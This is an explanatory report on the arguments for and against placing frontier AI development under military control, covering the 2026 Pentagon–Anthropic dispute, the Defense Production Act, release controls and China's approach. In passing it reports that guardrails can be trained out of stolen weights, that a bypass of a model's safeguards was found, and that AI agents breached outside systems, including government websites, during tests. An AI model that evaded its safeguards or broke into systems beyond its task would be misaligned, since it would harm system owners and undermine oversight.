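# Placing frontier AI development under military control: the arguments, the risks and the alternatives

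## What military control of AI development means

Military control of AI development means that a defense ministry or an armed service decides which AI systems to train, who holds the finished systems and how people may use them. The debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these models, and the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) buys access to them. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the Pentagon's dependence on those companies to a decades-long privatization of military technology.

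Government control of AI development is a set of separate powers, though its advocates often speak of it as one thing. An army, a civilian ministry and a company can each hold some of these powers at the same time.

### Models, weights and compute

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns from examples, whereas ordinary software follows hand-written instructions. It consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The final weights are, for practical purposes, the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research institute RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities.

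RAND counts a model as "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. Because this standard moves as models improve, a military that took over only today's best model would soon have an ordinary one. Lasting control therefore has to cover the development of new models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of that work. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with rewards and penalties that steer it toward the outputs they want. Post-training determines much of what the model will later refuse to do. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

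Deployment follows training and means putting the system to use, inside the company or with customers. Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests over a network to the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, which run the model and return the answer. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, but it cannot recall them afterwards. A ministry would need to govern training to decide which models are built, since governing deployment only lets it decide who may use existing ones.

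Weights and compute (the chips and data centers that train and run models) are the natural things to control. Weights are easy to copy, and a copy gives its holder almost full control of the model. RAND researcher Sella Nevo explained in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a holder who runs the model independently escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove trained-in guardrails with a little more training. Compute is bulky and expensive, so a state can find it, guard it or ration it, and training a frontier model requires a great deal of it.

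Controlling every model weight file and data center would not give the military complete control of AI development. It would still depend on the researchers who know how to build the next model. In a later report, RAND points out that the techniques behind AI progress are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, where they are far harder to contain than a set of weights. Developers can also reproduce part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.

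### Five powers

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, and recasts the issue as one of custody, release authority, access controls and ultimate decision rights. For the question of military control it helps to split the matter into five powers:

- ownership: legal title to the company or its assets;
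- command over training: deciding which models to build, from what data and with what built-in limits;
- custody: physical and technical possession of the weights and the machines they run on;
- release authority: deciding whether, when and to whom to make a model available;
- authority over use: deciding which tasks the model may and may not perform for those who have it.

Governments already hold some of these powers without the others. The Cairo Review reports that in 2026 the US government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public model from the AI company Anthropic. For a time, officials exercised release authority over the product of a company the government did not own. The US government also owns shares in the chipmaker Intel, but this does not by itself give it any of the other four powers.

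Authority over use has a legal part and a technical part, and the military can hold the first while a company holds the second. Under the contract published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to existing law and safety protocols. But OpenAI runs the models in the cloud and keeps full discretion over what it calls the safety stack, the filters and classifiers that monitor requests and can block them. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the legal scholar Jessica Tillipman asks what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful request, and finds no answer in the published terms.

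Anthropic, by contrast, told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models, no technical control over them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, the majority nonetheless stressed that Anthropic encodes restrictions into the model itself, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Whoever controls training can therefore still limit how a model is used, even after losing the ability to monitor it. Those limits are weaker against a skilled holder of the weights, who can train refusals away, as Nevo says, than against a user who can only send requests.

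Military control in the full sense means that a defense ministry or armed service commands the training of a model, decides who has custody of it and decides how it is used. Sole custody usually brings control over release, since whoever has the only copy can withhold it from everyone else. Military control does not require ownership, because officers can direct work at a company's plant, and the government can own a laboratory without putting the military in charge of it.

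### What military control is not

Nationalized AI companies may be owned by a civilian body rather than the military. Some advocates of nationalization do not want to strengthen the armed forces. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urges the American left to expropriate the AI companies and describes them as a dangerous enterprise embedding itself in the security state. Transferring the companies to the Pentagon would be nationalization, but it would hardly address that complaint.

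Under soft nationalization, AI labs stay privately owned, but the state gradually gains control over them through contracts, orders and rules. The mildest measures let it monitor the work, for example through reports on large training runs or resident inspectors like those the US nuclear regulator keeps at power plants. Stronger measures let officials block training runs above a certain size or sales to particular customers. Others require researchers to obtain security clearances. The strongest measures let the state appoint directors or executives, allocate compute itself, or take a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions.

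The reasons to expect this route in the United States are mostly practical. Frontier labs are closely tied to some of the largest companies in the world, so a takeover would be expensive and would invite years of litigation, and the government can get most of what it wants for security by combining several policy tools. The Cairo Review expects a similar sequence, from visibility to conditional permission and then to operational integration, with classified development and secure facilities, before outright seizure becomes a serious option. The term becomes too broad if it covers every reporting rule, since most American industries are heavily regulated and nobody calls them nationalized. It also doesn't specify which part of the government is in control. The resident inspector could be a civil servant from the Commerce Department or a colonel, and the lab would answer to quite different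 superiors in each case.

A centralized project puts all of a country's or an alliance's frontier training into one organization. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes a version under direct US government control that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Her design includes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. Such a project could report to a civilian agency or to the defense secretary, because centralization determines only how many organizations do the training. The expert board would be hard to fit into a military chain of command unless the law put its veto above the commander's orders.

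Ordinary military purchasing is the hardest of these to separate from control, because a large enough buyer starts to shape what it buys. The US government most often buys AI as commercial software, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology, starting from the vendor's standard terms, including usage limits. Agencies can negotiate tailored terms, but that takes longer. Under "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, the terms are whatever the two sides agree. In 2025 the Pentagon used these agreements to award Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI up to $200 million each.

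In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, and told the department to use models free of vendor policies that might limit lawful military applications. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reads the second instruction as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. Through a lawsuit, Biddle obtained records showing that the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). By September officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon's contract requirements can also become de facto rules well beyond military systems (Axios, *AI policy's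 new power center*, 2026).

All of this gives the Pentagon a say in post-training, but it does not yet put the Pentagon in command, because the company still chooses what to pre-train, keeps the original weights and can refuse the sale. Refusing can be expensive, as Anthropic found when it refused and was then excluded.

### Six cases

The definition is useful only if it classifies difficult cases. Here are six, with the powers that the military, rather than the state in general, holds in each.

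| Case | Ownership | Training | Custody | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's model on a classified network, by contract | No | Some influence | Depends on the deal | No | Yes, within contract and built-in limits |
| Military-held copy of a company's weights | No | Further tuning only | Yes, of that copy | In practice, for that copy | Yes |
| Government shareholding | No, unless the ministry holds the shares | No | No | No | No |
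| Order compelling a company to train a model | No | Yes, for that model | Only if the order requires delivery | Only if the order reserves it | As the order provides |
| Weapons laboratory under a civilian department | No | No | No | No | Only of what the laboratory supplies |
| Civilian scientists under army command | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Militaries now normally use frontier AI under contract on classified networks, and that use can be extensive. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the US military's uses of its Claude models. Claude also reached classified networks inside a system built by the defense contractor Palantir, so, as Tillipman points out, Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon may not fully determine how the model is used in the field. Heavy use makes a military dependent on a model but gives it no power to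 decide what the next model will be.

Giving the military a copy of the model's weights comes closer. The armed service could run the model without the company's knowledge and retrain it to change what it refuses to do, so the military would control that model. But development would stay with the company, and the copy would become outdated. A shareholding is the weakest of the six cases. Even a majority stake would put the state in charge of the company's board, and the armed forces would gain no control unless someone assigned them the votes.

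Military control does not require ownership, and legal compulsion shows this most clearly. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US executive compel companies to accept national defense contracts, and lets it control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use the act to monopolize the necessary compute, which would in effect ban frontier training outside its own project without the government owning any lab. She adds that the feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If the defense secretary directed such a program, specified the models and took delivery of the weights, it would be military control of private companies.

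The two laboratories in the table would look similar to a visitor, but they differ in who gives the orders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designs nuclear weapons but belongs to the Department of Energy, a civilian body. (It also uses frontier AI. Lawfare reports that the administration has deployed xAI's Grok model both there and across classified Pentagon networks.) If Livermore trained a frontier model, the state would own it, guard it and decide on its release, and the armed forces would still be a customer. Wartime Los Alamos counts as military because it was part of an Army project, although civilian physicists designed the atomic bomb there and few of its scientists were soldiers. A project is military in the sense that matters here if the armed forces command it, regardless of whether it builds weapons or how secret and closely guarded it is.

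A civilian ministry could in principle hold all five powers. It could own the labs, direct the training, guard the weights as closely as an army would, veto releases and supply the armed forces with models on request. An argument that frontier AI is too important or too easily stolen to leave with private companies may therefore justify extensive state control without giving a reason to put officers in charge. Testing the case for military control requires comparing it with equally extensive civilian government control, to see what giving an armed service command and custody adds or takes away.

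## How far the United States and China have gone

By December 2026 the US military had broad authority to use privately built frontier models and had arranged to run them on its classified networks. Other parts of the executive branch had gained some influence over when companies release new models. There is no public evidence of an American armed service commanding the training of a frontier model. China's government steers its private AI companies more closely than the US government steers its own, but outsiders know little about the Chinese military's role in this.

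The table sorts the main American steps of 2026 by the power each one affected.

| Step in 2026 | Power affected | Who gained it |
|---|---|---|
| January: Pentagon contracts must allow "any lawful use" | Use | The military |
| March: the Pentagon excludes Anthropic | Use, through pressure on other suppliers | The military |
| April: the National Security Agency begins using Anthropic's Mythos model | Use | The military |
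| May: eight companies agree to put their AI on classified networks | Use, and possibly custody of some copies | The military |
| June: an order invites companies to show the government models before release | Release, as an early look without a veto | The executive branch |
| June: officials discuss government shares in AI companies | Ownership, if it happens | A public fund, under the reported plans |
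| Mid-2026: the government restricts access to Fable 5 | Release | The executive branch; the military's part is unclear |
| October: Trump names leaders for a Super Intelligence Force | None formally | The White House |

The government does not take command of training in any row of the table. The Pentagon came closest in February, when it threatened to force Anthropic to supply its model on the military's terms.

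### The dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though both limits were only contract terms. The D.C. Circuit later said that autonomous warfare could involve Claude identifying an object as a military target, determining that it meets the criteria for attack and launching the strike.

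In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

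The Pentagon objected that no supplier should have a say in lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also cited questions that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. News reports in the court record tied the questions to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

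On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats rest on opposite premises, since the designation is for companies that endanger national security and the act is for companies that national security depends on.

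Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to switch. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, and wrote that he thought they were "very close here".

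Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and the courts reached different results largely because the laws differ. On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier because "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, but Lin found nothing to suggest that the company would sabotage its own product. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers.

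Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side in the appeals case, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Commanders do need to know in advance what a system will do. But the restrictions were in the contract, and the Pentagon had worked under them for months, so a dispute over their scope illustrates that uncertainty better than their existence does.

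On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, two to one, under a more broadly worded 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the motive is irrelevant. Anthropic had pointed out that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it. The majority focused on the next version, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new Claude through training and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's lawyer had also argued in May that a government that distrusted the model could simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

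Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, and did not consider a company's open enforcement of its own terms to be such an act. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably do so, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive. The petition was still pending in November, and the exclusion remained in force.

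The dispute was about who decides how Claude is used, and the Pentagon won it only indirectly, by gaining leverage over other suppliers. It has less access to Claude than in January, and Anthropic trains Claude as it did before. But the majority's point about future versions applies to any outside developer, since they all shape their next model through training. If the ruling survives, a defense secretary can treat a developer's training choices as a reason to exclude it. That may influence how companies train their models, but the Pentagon still cannot order them to build anything.

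### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act could in theory have given the Pentagon such an order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates several powers that people tend to run together when they mention the act. (He is a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

One power under the Defense Production Act only lets the government gather information. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that has since been rescinded. Another lets the government require a company to fill defense orders before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and few people dispute it. If the government applied it to Claude, the military would get the same product as other customers, but sooner.

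The president may also compel companies to accept contracts, and may allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War, but the executive has barely used the allocation power since. Courts have rarely tested these broader powers.

Whether the act's powers reach AI training depends on what the government asks for. If it demanded Claude without the two contractual limits, it would say that this is the same model, with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic would say that it sells no such product, and that the act does not clearly let the government compel a company to supply something it doesn't make. The act's regulations give Anthropic some support, because they normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, although the Commerce Department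 can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government on this question.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in refusals would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could answer that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has become skeptical when agencies find vast powers in ambiguous laws, and it recently struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs on such grounds. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had not granted the power. The comparison only partly helps Anthropic, because the FBI was relying on a much weaker statute. Forced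 retraining would also raise the unsettled free-speech question of whether a company's choices about what its model will refuse are a form of expression.

The act would matter most for military control if the government could use it to compel training. Removing contract terms gives the Pentagon more authority over how a model is used, but compelled retraining would give it command over post-training, at least for one model. An order to train a new model from scratch would go further. No court has ruled that the act allows the government to compel retraining or to order a new model.

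Hegseth chose the designation instead. The threat may still have had some effect, because defying an order under the act can bring criminal penalties, and a company would probably have to comply while it sued. When he made the threat, the act's authority ran only through September 2026, so any later order requires Congress to have renewed it.

### Does the Pentagon train models or host them?

The Pentagon hosts and tests frontier models, and has begun having some adapted, such as the "military-tuned" models of September. Public evidence does not show it training a frontier model from scratch.

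The most detailed account of the arrangement concerns Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role is largely over once it delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. A delivered model does not learn or change on its own, so to improve it Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces it. Before each new model enters service, the Pentagon and the cloud providers run their own security tests and check its answers to realistic prompts. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations. The Pentagon can therefore reject a model or ask for changes, much as it can when a manufacturer delivers an aircraft.

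Since May the Pentagon has had many more suppliers. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their technology on networks that handle secret and top-secret data, "for lawful operational use". It was unclear at the time whether all eight already had permission to operate on those networks. Michael said the Pentagon had learned that relying on any one partner was irresponsible. He said it now had both open-source and proprietary models.

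The mix of suppliers affects which models the Pentagon holds itself. It can keep and retrain its own copy of an open-source model, but it cannot do this with the models that OpenAI runs for it in the cloud.

The Pentagon's wide use of AI is a poor measure of military power. By May, five months after GenAI.mil launched, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used the platform, which is for unclassified work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that much of the department's work consists of printing briefing papers and filling out rigid forms, and she expects AI to help most there.

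A secret training program remains possible. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's mission is unchanged and existing programs continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that outside experts want the office to publish more about itself, as it used to. A frontier training run needs so many chips that the Pentagon would struggle to hide one completely, though a classified run inside a commercial data center would be easier to conceal.

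The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, has gone furthest in using a model that the public cannot get. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, and gave it to selected companies and government partners. News outlets soon reported that the NSA was deploying it. By early June, according to The Cairo Review, the agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had placed its own engineers inside the agency. At the time, the Pentagon was telling two courts that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain the contradiction. The arrangement shows how much a military agency can do with authority only over how it uses a model, since Anthropic trained Mythos and chose who would receive it.

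### Release: the June order and Fable 5

The US government gained more influence over the release of frontier models in the middle of the year, mostly outside the military. An executive order in June set up a voluntary procedure for frontier labs to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. The government tests the models under classified and confidential conditions. The White House had pulled back an earlier version of the order in late May. The final order rejects licensing, so a company needs no permission to release a model. The Cairo Review describes the result as "state access without formal state control".

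It is less certain how voluntary this is in practice. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and regular consultation before major launches. A company that wants government help with chips, electricity and export licenses has good reason to go along.

The restriction on Fable 5 went beyond the order's procedure. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had judged it ready for release. The government said it had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, but it gave no evidence or specifics. Public reporting suggests Amazon Web Services had alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic maintained that the issue was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, but the government's view prevailed for a time.

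Who made that decision is only partly known. The Cairo Review infers that the NSA probably took part, along with the Commerce Department and other national security officials, and describes a process they improvised with the companies. If Commerce led, the episode is an example of civilian control, but if the NSA's assessment was decisive, a military agency had a large informal influence over the release of a civilian product. Either way, the government did not take custody of the weights or tell Anthropic what to train.

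### Equity stakes and the Super Intelligence Force

In June Trump confirmed that officials were discussing government stakes in leading AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan under which OpenAI would donate shares to a fund and American households would receive part of the returns. Trump spoke of the public becoming "a partner with the companies". That same week Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said the two of them were not so far apart on economics.

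These proposals are about who receives the profits. The most explicit official reference to a takeover is in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work). The Cairo Review describes this as an early sign of contingency planning.

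The Super Intelligence Force is less military than its name suggests. *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) reports that Trump first suggested an "AI Force" in September and promised that "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it". An executive order of September 29 then directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that a one-page accord with AI companies came out the same day, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The accord has no penalties or timeline.

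In early October Trump named four officials to lead the force: the intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, the government's personnel director Scott Kupor, and Michael. The force's task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no troops, laboratories or models, and Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the force also has no statutory authority or budget.

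Michael's membership still matters because he negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon and now helps to coordinate policy toward the whole industry. In a later interview he vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Export controls could cut a company off from its foreign customers, so they threaten its revenue even if it never sells to the military. That gives a Pentagon official a way to pressure companies over the release of their models, and perhaps over training, through powers that the Pentagon itself does not hold.

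### How China steers its AI companies

Much of what follows on China comes from one analyst's essay in The Cairo Review, which argues that Beijing has less need to seize AI companies because it can already direct them in many other ways.

Some of these tools apply when a model is released. Developers have to file or register their models, and cybersecurity reviews and data rules give officials further grounds to intervene. The state can also influence how models are used through procurement, since it and the companies it owns are large customers and can set conditions. The Communist Party also has its own channels into private firms, which officials can use to give guidance without a law or a public order.

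China comes closest to commanding AI training through state-provided compute. The agency that supervises its centrally owned companies (SASAC) has pushed them to invest more in compute and form AI partnerships. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for compute leasing, government purchases of compute services, and national monitoring and dispatch of compute. A lab that depends on chips from a state-owned provider can train only what that provider will support. Officials could use this dependence to favor some projects and withhold compute from others, while the lab remained a private company.

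Seizing the leading Chinese labs could also damage the capabilities Beijing wants to keep, because the labs depend on elite engineers, open research networks and commercial customers. A lab that answered mainly to bureaucrats could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state compute. Chinese policymakers show some awareness of this risk in documents that stress pay reform, freedom to move between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed that private firms are an important part of the system.

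The essay lists conditions that could change Beijing's mind, including a lab that becomes indispensable and resists guidance, a serious AI accident or misuse, a war or crisis over Taiwan, an American breakthrough while China still depends on companies that do not share the state's aims, and loss of control over compute (for example, because labs train on foreign clusters). Even then, the author expects Beijing to try tighter licensing, mandatory government access and direct instructions first.

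All of this is control by the party and civilian agencies. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also answer to the party, so the party could quickly give them access to a private lab's work. In official statements on military AI, China insists on systems that are "safe, reliable, controllable" and leaves final authority with the state. A Chinese lab that tried to keep Anthropic's two limits would have little basis for doing so. But the party can steer a company without putting military officers in charge of it, and the available evidence suggests that it does.

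The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex, in contrast to Anthropic and OpenAI. This claim deserves some caution because its author favors bringing China into a shared system of AI governance, and because China has no equivalent of the lawsuits that revealed so much about the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so a PLA unit could download one and adapt it without contacting the developer. The lack of visible links is therefore weak evidence about whether the PLA uses these models. It is better evidence that the PLA does not direct their development, because directing a company's training would require long and regular dealings with its staff, which are harder to hide.

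## The case for military control

Neither the United States nor China has put its military in charge of frontier AI. Several American writers and officials think the state should take over frontier AI development, or expect that it soon will. They argue that the technology is too strategically important to leave to companies, that the people who run those companies are unelected, and that only a single authority can stop the companies from racing one another. Almost all of them mean government control, and most don't make the further argument needed to justify military control.

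### Strategic importance

Spelled out, the strategic argument has three premises:

1. Advanced AI may give the country that has it first a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.
2. A state cannot leave such a thing in private hands.
3. The military is the right body to hold it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this case in 2024. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that the technology will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He finds it absurd that Washington would leave its development to a startup, and compares this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He also thinks no private company could protect the model weights from Chinese spies.

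Mark Beall, who used to work on AI at the Pentagon, also accepts in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) that AGI could bring a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. He wants America to win the economic and military competition with China, but he thinks nobody can win the race to superintelligence because nobody knows how to steer such systems reliably. He therefore wants a treaty with Beijing on superintelligence. He mentions nationalization only as an emergency measure, in case AGI development threatens the constitutional order or upsets its checks and balances. His concern there is the power of American labs at home, and his remedy is a large project built on government partnerships that allies could join.

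The most official endorsement came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI as AI that at least equals humans in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which are two different thresholds. A country that reached the lower one would gain a huge supply of competent workers, but a decisive advantage is much easier to imagine at the higher one. The Obsolete Newsletter complained at the time that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". A year later, the commission's top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags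 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

Neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission shows that the military should be in charge. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary's only stated task was to grant the project a "DX rating", which moves its orders to the front of suppliers' queues. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The precedents he cited included the civilian Apollo program. Aschenbrenner calls his project "integrally a defense project", but he expects the labs' relationship with the Pentagon to resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He says researchers might become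 military employees but wouldn't have to.

*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, written by Major General Jake Kwon and the scholar Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls building and securing AI infrastructure "a quintessentially Army problem to solve". It proposes that reserve and National Guard units help build data centers and power plants, that Army counterintelligence and cyber teams help companies protect them, and that the Army train workers for the industry. Though a general co-wrote it, the paper doesn't propose that the Army take command or that officers decide which models to train.

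Supporters of military control could argue that it saves time. If a country's lead in AI lasts only months and the first urgent uses are military, transferring a model from a civilian developer to an armed service would take time the country can't spare. On this view, the service that must use the model should therefore command its training. The argument is serious, but it assumes that military uses come first and matter most.

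### A weapon or a general-purpose technology

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, reject that assumption. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so he takes military needs seriously. They think it is dangerous to treat AGI as a "wonder weapon" that brings victory merely by existing, because it will be useful in countless fields and national power will depend on how widely a country applies it. They would model an AGI program on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Both programs cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, equal to about $100 billion today, but the Manhattan Project was secret, led by the military and devoted to a single product, while Apollo was public and its technologies served civilian and military purposes.

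Every tank and missile depends on electricity, as *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out, yet private firms developed and spread it and the government remained a customer. Steel and computing followed a similar course. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) describes AI development as a long-term effort across a whole society, unlike a weapons project, which has an end. An army that took over frontier AI would therefore have to run the research indefinitely, and it would decide what much of the civilian economy may use.

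Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, and that these flourished once the government had dealt with the military ones. Boeing likewise built bombers for the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner. He expects companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence after the most dangerous period has passed. But a government can keep a bomber while a company sells an airliner because they are separate machines, whereas people could use the same model weights to plan an attack or help a hospital. To reserve the military uses, an army would have to withhold the model or release a restricted version, so civilian access would depend on the army's decision.

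A better argument for military control is that superintelligence, unlike electricity, could do research. If it could compress decades of weapons development into a few years, a short lead might be decisive even though the technology was also useful for everything else. The disagreement is then about how quickly the benefits arrive. If they arrive gradually and through wide adoption, a country that restricts its best models to a military facility will fall behind one that makes them widely available, but if they arrive suddenly, whoever holds the best model may win before adoption matters.

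The NSA's use of Mythos is some evidence that a general-purpose model can have military value before the public gets it. But the agency didn't need to direct the model's training, and this weakens the case for military control of AI development more than the case for giving the military early access.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is that a government project is coming, whether or not it is good. He expected alarming demonstrations, perhaps of AI autonomously hacking critical systems, and a somber mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. Officials would start asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. By 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would have merged more or less voluntarily, Congress would have appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would have moved to a secure site. Superintelligence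 would follow by 2030.

The alarm came roughly when predicted. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases of their agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Washington's response has been much weaker than predicted. Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month and then signed a voluntary accord with the companies, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

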